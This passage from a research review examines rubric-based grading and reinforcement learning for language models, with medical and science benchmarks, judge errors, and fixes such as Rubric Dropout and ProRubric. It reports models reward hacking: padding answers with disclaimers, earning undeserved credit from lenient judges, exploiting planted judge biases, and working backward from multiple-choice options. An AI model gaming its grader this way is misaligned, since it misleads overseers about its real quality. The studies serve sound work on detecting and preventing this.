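| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | Not met | Met |
| Shows the steps to 780 mEq, then notes the safer dose | 0.7 | Not met | Not met |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood results | 0.7 | Met | Not met |
| Says the results indicate severe acidosis that needs caution | 0.3 | Met | Not met |
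| Mentions the risk of correcting too fast | 0.9 | Not met | Met |
| **Reward** | | **0.38** | **0.49** |

The fourth criterion has two parts, and A meets only one. If a lenient judge still marks the criterion as met, A's reward rises to 0.51 and the riskier answer wins.

### What made rubrics popular

HealthBench, a medical benchmark, helped establish the format. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop its 5,000 health conversations and their rubrics. Leading models doubled their average scores within a year but remained unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing context.

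Gunjal and colleagues then used rubrics to train Qwen2.5-7B on some HealthBench questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. They tested the model on 1,000 other questions.

| What the judge saw during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The answer alone | 23.9% |
| The answer and a reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
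| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

In a larger experiment with other medical and science questions, rubrics improved results by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA, compared with training on scores for the answer alone. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as "response is concise", did worse than criteria written for each question.

In the best-performing version, these gains came from having the judge read the whole rubric and give the answer one score from 1 to 10, not from adding up yes-or-no verdicts. The rubric may therefore have helped mainly because it listed what to look for, as the instructions did when judges compared candidates one aspect at a time. HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics, so the smaller gain on GPQA is better evidence that the model improved at more than satisfying rubrics.

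### Credit for criteria the answer doesn't meet

A rubric reward can rise without real improvement because the judge gives credit for a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or because the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied both problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three newer models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the verdicts but did not influence training. On the original model's medical answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of criteria and GPT-OSS-120B on 92.1%.

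Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria for which the model had just begun to receive credit were rejected by all three panel members.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of medical training with the weak judge, the panel considered about two-thirds of the new credit undeserved. This share covers only new credit, so it could rise partly because the model had fewer real improvements left to make. But the model's answers also got worse later in training. On HealthBench, which the researchers used only for testing, the model trained with the weak judge improved from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge reached 31.9%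 and ended at 31.6%.

Training a larger model didn't prevent the problem. With the weak judge, the share of new credit that was undeserved rose by about 25 percentage points whether the trained model had 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters.

The researchers used AI models to analyze 53,447 undeserved credits and found three kinds of mistake. The table illustrates each with the stroke memo.

| The judge's mistake | Share | Criterion | What the judge accepts |
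|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a criterion | 36.0% | Names the confound and explains how it affects the result | A memo that names the confound without explaining its effect |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | States that the study can't show the drug lowers the risk | A memo that calls for more research |
| Matching the topic instead of the exact point | 29.4% | States that most patients on the drug had controlled blood pressure | A memo that lists high blood pressure as a cause of stroke |

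The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. Splitting the first criterion in two would stop a judge from giving full credit to an answer that meets only half of it. But a model could then earn credit for naming the confound without explaining why it matters.

### Correct verdicts can still reward worse answers

Improving the judge doesn't help if the rubric omits something important. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model's medical answers with those of the model trained under the strong judge. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same three models preferred the original on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without using the rubric:

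| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

This result may be partly due to the instructions for judging without the rubric. The panel had to count false claims and rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it favors the original model's short answers more than simply asking which answer is better would.

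Mahmoud and colleagues think the trained model's answers got worse because of what the rubrics reward. They sorted 12,956 criteria into *presence criteria*, which an answer meets by containing something, and *absence criteria*, which it meets by avoiding something, such as a false statement. Presence criteria made up 90.2% of the weight, absence criteria made up 8.6%, and criteria that fit neither group made up the rest.

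During training, the share of presence criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The biggest gain was on safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. A model can add "consult a healthcare provider" to almost any medical answer without any more information about the question.

Among answers to the same question, those that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20), but the proportion of claims that were false was about the same (−0.01). This suggests that these answers had more errors mainly because they made more claims. Since these are only correlations, testing the explanation would require training a model on rubrics that give more weight to absence criteria and checking whether its answers still got worse.

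### Why it is easier to list what should appear

A rubric writer can find most of the criteria for what an answer should include by reading a good answer. The reference answer on bicarbonate contains a formula, a dose and a reason for caution, and each can become a criterion. But the reference answer doesn't show the many ways another answer could fail. Another answer might contain a made-up drug interaction, a child's dose for an adult, or urgent advice that doesn't appear until the tenth paragraph. The rubric writer has to guess which mistakes a particular model will make, and the model may start making new ones during training.

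Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics included some guesses of this kind, which they called "pitfalls". The trained model scored 37.2% on HealthBench whether or not the rubrics included them. The researchers suggest that a model writing a rubric has trouble predicting the failures that matter.

A broad criterion such as "contains no medically incorrect statements" covers many failures, but the judge has to check every statement in the answer to apply it. That is almost as hard as the open-ended judgment the criterion was meant to replace. Like all-or-nothing scoring, the criterion also treats one minor error the same as ten serious ones.

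Some presence criteria reward things no reader would want. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) reproduces a rubric for a question about the age at which children typically get nursemaid's elbow, a common elbow injury. One sentence could answer the question, but the rubric's 16 criteria include using two technical synonyms at least twice each, adding a section on the upper age limit, and giving a numbered list of anatomical factors. Another criterion rewards brevity. The rubric comes from RubricHub, the collection that Mahmoud and colleagues used for training, so poorly chosen criteria may explain some of their results.

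Rubrics may not capture overall quality even when better writers produce them. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiment, physicians' rubrics did about as well as those a model wrote from reference answers. Physicians' rubrics for HealthBench also favor presence criteria, though less strongly, with 76.1% of the weight on presence and 22.5% on absence.

### Ignoring some criteria at random

A model can learn a template that satisfies the same criteria at every training step. For example, it could start every answer with a bulleted summary to get credit for being "well-organized". Yang and colleagues' remedy, Rubric Dropout, randomly drops some of the criteria at each step, usually 30% to 50%. The judge scores all answers to the same question on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards are still comparable.

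They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the models on 1,000 hard HealthBench questions and a set of research questions called ResearchQA, both separate from the training data. The table gives Sonnet's scores for the largest model, which has 8 billion parameters.

| Test | Criteria ignored | Best score | Average over steps 400–600 |
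|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard | None | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| HealthBench-Hard | About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| ResearchQA | None | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| ResearchQA | About 50% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On ResearchQA, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout and 21.5 points without it. Training without dropout and stopping at the peak would have produced a better model than training with dropout for all 600 steps. But finding that peak requires a stronger judge, and the stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, cost about 20 times as much as the training judge.

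The medical gains could be due to chance. The largest, 3.0 points, was for the 4-billion-parameter model, which averaged 26.2% with dropout and 23.2% without it. A second run with the same dropout setting averaged 23.1%, no better than without dropout. Nearly all the other results come from single runs. The ResearchQA gains are more convincing because they appeared at all three model sizes.

Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words, which weakens dropout. If two criteria are near-copies and each has a 50% chance of being ignored, both disappear only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore tried grouping similar criteria and ignoring or keeping each group as a whole. This did better than ordinary dropout in all six of their main comparisons. But one comparison, on the medical model with 4 billion parameters, also had an earlier pair of runs, and ordinary dropout did better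 in that pair.

### Requiring criteria to hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) blames the weighted sum of rubric criteria, because a model that misses the most important criterion can make up the points with easier ones. Before any training, the researchers edited 300 medical answers to test how the reward changed. Mentioning an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

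They then trained Qwen3-4B and measured its score on HealthBench's question-specific rubrics and its *appropriateness*, which is its score on separate physician-written criteria held out of training. These criteria cover decisions such as whether an answer clearly tells someone to seek emergency care.

| Reward used in training | Rubric score | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
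| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with shorter answers | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, with credit only for complete groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, with one score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the model trained on the weighted sum replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the answer shouldn't bury its advice to seek care. Making answers 42% shorter hardly changed appropriateness, so length alone doesn't explain the low scores.

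ProRubric, the proposed fix, sorts criteria into two to five groups that reflect stages of a medical decision. A model rewrites each group as a single description and adds a condition that would make the answer fail, such as delaying urgent care. The judge gives one verdict per group.

In the bicarbonate example, the three criteria about the dose and its risks could form one group, and the four about the calculation could form another. Answer B would still score 0.49, but answer A would fall from 0.38 to 0 because it completes neither group. Grouping doesn't correct the judge's mistakes, though. If the judge wrongly accepted A's calculation as meeting the two-part criterion, A would complete the calculation group and win again, 0.51 to 0.49.

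Grouping the criteria without rewriting them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so the weighted sum caused at least part of that loss. But requiring a response to meet every criterion in a group doesn't seem essential. Giving partial credit within ProRubric's groups worked about as well (36.3), and so did giving a single score for the whole list. In all these versions, the judge considers several criteria together, which brings back some of the open-ended judgment that separate verdicts were meant to avoid.

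Even with ProRubric, the trained model scored 17 points lower on appropriateness than the untrained model. Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation, that the rubrics omit important failures, could account for some of the remaining loss. Another possible cause is that ProRubric still adds the groups' scores together, so a model can fail one group and gain points from another.

Appropriateness is itself scored on yes-or-no criteria, so such criteria can detect this kind of damage if someone thinks to write them. Judges without a rubric were less consistent. In medicine, both of the study's judges preferred the untrained model to the one trained on the weighted sum, but in science, GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 90.3% of comparisons and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in only 1.2%. The effect of training on the weighted sum also varied by subject, lowering appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine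 but raising it by 16.0 in writing.

### Updating the criteria and detecting reward hacking

Fixed criteria can't cover failures that first appear during training. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest updating the criteria as the model changes, but they didn't test this. Someone would still have to notice each new failure before adding a criterion for it.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether an AI agent could find such failures in training logs. They gave the judge a known bias, such as a 0.5 bonus for answers that included self-praise, so that they could establish when a model began to exploit it. This happened in six of eight runs, between steps 68 and 478. Models began exploiting a bias sooner when the behavior it rewarded was already common in good answers.

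The agent saw the questions, answers, rubrics and scores, but not the bias. It found the problem in all six runs by comparing early answers with later ones. The best version's estimates of when the hacking began fell outside the researchers' expected ranges by a total of only 11 steps across the six runs. Monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six cases.

All six runs contained reward hacking, so they can't show how often the agent raises false alarms. Artificial biases, such as a bonus for self-praise, may also be easier to recognize than a gradual loss of accuracy as answers become more complete. The agent doesn't repair the reward, though a developer could use its findings to write new criteria.

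Mahmoud and colleagues developed a warning signal that doesn't need another judge. They show the model the rubric, have it write answers, and measure how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric:

gap = average log P(answer | question) − average log P(answer | question and rubric)

The averages are per token. The gap is normally negative and moves toward 0 as the model learns to write the same way without the rubric as with it. Under the weak judge, the gap came closest to 0 within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores, while the weak judge's scores kept rising, so a developer could use the gap to decide when to stop training.

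The signal can't reveal a criterion missing from the rubric, because its target is answers written to satisfy that rubric. Under the strong judge, the gap kept shrinking until the end of training, even though the panel preferred the original model's answers when it judged without the rubric.

The same experiment shows that much of the difficulty lies in knowing what to include. The panel gave the untrained model 75% of the available credit on medical questions when the model could see the rubric and 25% when it couldn't. Training with the weak judge never raised the score without the rubric above 38%.

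### Different judges can make the same mistakes

Most of these experiments use one AI model to check another, which works best if the two make different mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested this with Jev, a model that gives a probability for each permitted verdict but writes no reasoning or explanation. They compared it with three ordinary language models on nine sets of human judgments.

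Seven of the sets used mostly graded criteria, such as rating an essay's grammar on several levels. The researchers took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of these sets. The language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 96.0% of their verdicts on these items, compared with 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. The figure was still 94.8% with larger models from the same companies.

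The overlap was smaller on HealthBench's yes-or-no criteria, where the language models repeated 44.4% of the most confident errors made by Perplexity's Decider, another language model, compared with the 24.8% expected by chance. They were still right more often than wrong on these items. Majority votes didn't reliably beat the best single judge on any of the nine sets.

Some of these "errors" may be reasonable opinions. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on items with several human raters, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed. The raters may also have followed conventions that the written criteria didn't include.

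The members of Mahmoud and colleagues' panel may also share errors, which could partly explain why each member agreed with the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria. On a separate set of answers that medical experts had graded, the panel's unanimous verdicts had a macro-F1 of 80.5, compared with 80.2 for the strong training judge and 76.3 for the weak one. By that measure, the panel was hardly more accurate than the strong judge it was checking. The panel rejected 15% to 21% of the new credit in medicine, and some of those rejections may have been its own mistakes.

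The difference between the weak and strong judges is more certain because it also appeared in the HealthBench scores. But only AI judges compared the trained model's answers with the original's, so it is unclear whether doctors would also prefer the original's.

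## Does performance on the reduced task predict performance on the open-ended one?

Most experiments on reductions measure success only on the reduced task. Researchers can test whether the results carry over to the open-ended task by keeping the questions the same and changing only the format. Some of these experiments test *answering* (producing a solution), and others test *judging* (deciding whether someone else's solution is good). A model that passes a multiple-choice exam may be unable to write the answers itself, but we can't infer from this how well it would grade someone else's answers.

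Models usually score higher when they can see answer options, though the size of the advantage depends partly on how strictly graders mark free-form answers. There is less evidence about judging, and nearly all of it comes from AI judges.

### Picking an answer without being able to produce it

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), Chandak, Goel and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question. It was right 83% of the time on TruthfulQA v2, which has two options per question, and 41% of the time on MMLU-Pro, which has ten. On MMMU-Pro, a test about images, it scored 51% without seeing the question or the image.

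Adding more wrong options doesn't necessarily help. MMLU-Pro adds model-written wrong options to questions from the older MMLU, which has only four options per question. Random guessing then scores 10% instead of 25%, but Qwen3-4B did slightly better on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU (39%). The model-written options may have a recognizable style.

These results show what a model could exploit, which may be more than models normally exploit. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. Chandak and colleagues therefore also tested Qwen2.5-7B on difficult mathematics problems in several formats. A program checked its free answers, and they measured how well each of the other methods agreed with the program, problem by problem, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

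| Method | Agreement |
|---|---|
| The model picks one of the options | 0.26 |
| The model says whether each option is right, one at a time | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 judges the free answer without a reference answer | 0.72 |
| A very small model compares the free answer with a reference answer | 0.97 |

In the multiple-choice format, 85% of the errors gave the model credit for problems it couldn't solve on its own. Judging options one at a time put the model's accuracy at about 50%, close to the 52% from comparing free answers with a reference, but it often gave credit for different problems. Similar average scores can therefore hide differences in which problems two formats credit the model with solving.

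Models' accuracy on the science questions in GPQA Diamond fell by more than 20% when the answer options were removed, and some models changed places in the ranking. But Chandak and colleagues could include only questions that made sense without options and had a single correct answer, which excluded more than half of the questions in their two science and general-knowledge tests. A request for a stroke memo would also be excluded, because many different memos could be good.

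### When the model sees the options

A model with options can guess, so some advantage is to be expected. If it can answer a share *A* of questions freely and guesses among *k* options on the rest, its expected multiple-choice score is

A + (1 − A) / k

A model that can answer 60% of questions without seeing options should score 70% when given four options, if it guesses at random on the rest. If it scores 85%, the other 15 points must come from something else, such as eliminating implausible options or working backward from the options.

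Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) used this calculation in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* to compare 27 models on 15 sets of questions. Multiple-choice scores predicted free-answer scores well as long as the models did all their reasoning before seeing the options. Large models that could reason with the options in view did much better on multiple choice than their free-answer scores would predict. Replacing one option with "none of the above" reduced this advantage, but making the wrong options harder didn't reliably do so. A later summary of the paper adds that the wrong option a model picks often misrepresents the mistake it made.

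### How much of the gap comes from the grader

Strict grading of free answers can make the advantage of multiple choice look larger. Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026), in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, gave four AI systems questions about videos from six benchmarks, with and without answer options. Two AI judges rated each free answer from 0 to 100 by comparing it with the text of the correct option. The researchers then had to choose what rating counted as correct. The table averages the results over all systems, benchmarks and judges.

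| Lowest rating that counts as correct | Accuracy of free answers | Lead of multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61.8% | 13.0 points |
| 60 | 59.6% | 15.2 points |
| 70 | 54.0% | 20.7 points |
| 80 | 45.7% | 29.1 points |
| 90 | 32.5% | 42.2 points |

Multiple choice came out ahead in 47 of 48 combinations, and the exception was at the lowest threshold. But the size of its lead varied more than threefold depending on the threshold, and at the researchers' chosen threshold of 80, the two judges' results for the same answers differed by up to 11.9 points.

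In an extreme case, the benchmark EgoSchema, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 80.6% when given options, but its free answers scored 22.6% with one judge and 30.2% with the other. When another model matched each free answer to the closest option, the score rose to 73.9%. Many of the free answers must have been close enough to identify the right option but too different from its wording to earn a rating of 80. Matching can also give a vague answer full credit if the other options are even less similar to it.

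Three of the four systems were agents that searched the video in several steps. Piercy and colleagues withheld the options from these agents until they had finished searching. The agents' scores stayed within 3.4 points of their ordinary multiple-choice scores on every benchmark, so the options helped mainly with the final answer and not with finding evidence.

Some questions were easy to answer without watching the video. One asks which two materials a person used to stir paint in a coconut shell, and only one of the five options names two materials. Without the video, Gemini scored 47.6% on EgoSchema, where guessing gives 20%.

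### The case for closed formats

Open grading can make results hard to reproduce. In *PRISMM-Bench*, Selch, Hou and colleagues (2025) collected 384 inconsistencies that peer reviewers had found in scientific papers, such as a figure that contradicts the text, and turned them into four-option questions. To justify this format, they had eight models describe some of the inconsistencies in their own words and three AI judges rate the descriptions from 1 to 5.

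The judges disagreed about how good the same descriptions were. When they could see the relevant part of the paper, GPT-5 gave InternVL 3.5 38B an average score of 1.98, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it 2.26 and GLM 4.5V gave it 2.84. Some models moved two or three places in the ranking depending on the judge, and GPT-5 could rate the same answer differently when asked again. GPT-5 and Gemini each ranked their own descriptions first. Still, all three judges agreed on which two models were best, so open grading was more reliable for large differences than for small ones.

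In the multiple-choice version, Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the right inconsistency 57.6% of the time without seeing any of the paper, compared with 25% for guessing. Selch and colleagues rewrote the options in a uniform, structured format with fewer stylistic clues, which lowered its accuracy to 34.0%. People in their user study relied very little on such clues, so multiple choice may be a fairer test of people than of models.

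A closed format also changes what the test-taker has to notice. An option that reads "the patients' blood pressure was already under control" reveals the confound in the stroke memo, so the test-taker only has to recognize that it matters.

Closed formats still need a grader, because a program has to find the chosen option in the model's output. In the video study, one benchmark's official program accepted a bare letter but not a letter in parentheses. It scored a run at 17.3%, and a more flexible program scored the same run at 50.8%. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) reports similar problems in eight cybersecurity benchmarks, which consist largely of multiple-choice questions. Changing only how answers were extracted moved one model's score by 79.7 points, though the median change was 1.3. These errors are easier to fix than disagreements between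 judges, because anyone can read the output and see which option the model chose.

### Judging the same content in different formats

A reference answer also helped the judge in the mathematics experiment. DeepSeek-V3's agreement with the program rose from 0.72 to 0.98 when the judge could compare the model's answers with the correct ones. The reference replaces an open question ("is this right?") with a simpler one ("do these mean the same thing?"). On the science and general-knowledge questions, where people graded the answers, leading AI judges were tested without a reference, and over 80% of their errors were wrong answers they accepted.

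Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, tested more directly how format affects judges. They took 40 questions from HaluEval, a collection of true and false answers, and wrote six replies to each, in both multiple-choice and free-text versions. The replies gave the right answer, gave a wrong one, switched from right to wrong, switched from wrong to right, gave no answer, or left two answers unresolved. The judges always had the correct answer for reference.

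Jev, the model that gives verdicts without written reasoning, agreed with the labels on 100% of the multiple-choice replies and 92.5% of the free-text ones. GPT-4.1 mini's agreement fell from 82.9% to 78.3%. But the labels caused part of Jev's drop. For one question the correct answer was "1930s", and Jev accepted "the period of Great Depression", which HaluEval labels as wrong. Multiple-choice replies avoid this problem because the judge only has to identify the chosen option. So the experiment doesn't show that Jev understood the free-text replies less well.

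Li and colleagues also tried to simplify the judge's task, but the verdicts didn't improve. They asked the judge which option a multiple-choice reply had chosen, rather than whether the reply was right, and a program compared that option with the correct one. On 150 replies from earlier experiments, Jev's agreement with the labels fell from 91.3% to 86.0%, a difference that could be due to chance, and GPT-4.1 mini's stayed at 87.3%.

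The judges did much worse on longer text. The table shows how often they correctly said whether a text contained made-up information. Guessing would give 50%.

| Judge | Summaries, with the source document | General answers, without a reference | Average confidence without a reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 69.8% | 53.5% | 91% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 69.0% | 54.0% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 | 69.3% | 56.0% | 96% |

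Two small open-weight judges also performed near chance without a reference. High confidence didn't indicate which verdicts were right, so developers couldn't have fixed the problem by keeping only high-confidence verdicts.

These results don't isolate the effect of removing the reference, because the summaries and the general answers are different texts with labels from different sources. Some labels may be wrong. In another part of HaluEval, human reviewers looked at 26 short answers that both Jev and GPT-6 had misjudged according to the labels, and agreed with the judges on 24 of them. Nobody rechecked the labels for the longer texts. The judges couldn't search the web, and the researchers didn't run GPT-6 on these longer texts.

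A judge's score on one closed test may not predict its score even on another closed test. Jev and GPT-6 both chose the better answer in 92.5% of 1,500 pairs from RewardBench. On 350 harder pairs from JudgeBench, which often require checking mathematics, code or logic, Jev scored 78.6% and GPT-6 scored 93.1%. A developer who had only the RewardBench results might have chosen Jev, which costs far less, for work it can't do well.

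### Does a more accurate judge train a better model?

Developers often choose a judge by how well its verdicts agree with a set of trusted labels. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether this agreement predicts how useful the judge is for training. They trained two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B, on medical and science questions with rubrics. For each criterion, the judge gave either a true-or-false verdict or a rating from 0 to 10. The trusted labels came from a majority vote of three stronger AI models, one of which, GPT-OSS-120B, also scored the trained models.

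With GPT-OSS-20B as the training judge, ratings agreed less well with the trusted labels than true-or-false verdicts did in all four settings. But the ratings produced the better model in seven of eight comparisons:

| Test | Qwen2.5-1.5B, true or false | Qwen2.5-1.5B, ratings | Qwen3-1.7B, true or false | Qwen3-1.7B, ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 15.8 | 16.4 | 26.1 | 26.9 |
| Other medical questions | 28.0 | 28.5 | 32.1 | 32.6 |
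| ResearchQA | 38.3 | 40.2 | 55.7 | 58.9 |
| Other science questions | 33.4 | 34.9 | 52.2 | 52.0 |

The likely reason is that ratings produce fewer ties. Suppose a criterion requires a stroke memo to explain how blood pressure could account for the result. One memo mentions blood pressure without explaining its effect, and another doesn't mention blood pressure at all. Both fail under true-or-false marking, but with ratings of 4 and 0, the training algorithm could favor the memo that came closer. A judge that makes more mistakes overall can therefore still provide a better training signal.

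Most of these gains are small, and some are within the variation between runs. With a weaker judge, Qwen2.5-3B, ratings produced the better model in only three of eight comparisons. Accuracy and training results also agreed more closely for other changes to the procedure. Having the judge give its verdict before its explanation produced the highest accuracy in five of eight settings and the best model in 12 of 16 comparisons. Checking every criterion in one call lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings and produced a worse model in 10 of 16 comparisons. So accuracy is useful evidence about a training judge, but it can fail to reflect an advantage such as fewer ties.

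Zhang and colleagues had judges pick the best of several answers from an untrained model. The chosen answers scored 7.8 points higher than a single answer when there were 4 candidates and 17.2 points higher when there were 40. These experiments varied the number of candidates but not the form of the verdicts, so they don't show whether more accurate judges select better. Skill at choosing among finished answers also didn't fully carry over to unfinished ones. When judges repeatedly chose which partial answers Llama-3.1-8B should continue, its score on science questions fell from 55.1 to between 40.5 and 54.8.

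All the final scores come from rubrics, and Mahmoud and colleagues' judges often preferred the untrained model when they could no longer see the rubric. Zhang and colleagues' results therefore show which judge produces answers that satisfy more criteria, but not which produces better answers overall.

### The experiment that would test this directly

A direct test would start with free-form outputs, such as stroke memos, after experts had established their quality. Researchers would randomly assign similar judges to assess the same memos as a whole, in pairs, claim by claim, or with a rubric, with equal time and access to sources. They would compare each group's conclusions with the experts' and record which kinds of error each group missed. Judges could also write down any problems before seeing a rubric or a second memo, much as the video agents finished searching before they saw the options.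 This would show whether judges notice a confound themselves or only recognize it once someone else has pointed it out.

Nobody seems to have tested whether human judges' performance on the reduced task predicts their performance on the open-ended one. Shah and colleagues compared people's scores with their choices between pairs, but on short tasks for online workers. Carro and colleagues tested whether debate helps people, but supplied two statements and guaranteed that one was true. Chandak and colleagues' human graders assessed free answers, but always had the correct answer.

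The amount of work required may be one reason. Researchers would need about 350 independent judgments in each format to reliably distinguish one in which judges are 60% accurate from one in which they are 70% accurate. Experts took more than an hour for each comparison in GDPval, so testing four formats on similar work could take around 1,400 hours, not counting the time to establish the right verdicts. To learn whether the results hold up in training, they would then have to train a model on each format's verdicts and repeat the experiment on its new outputs.
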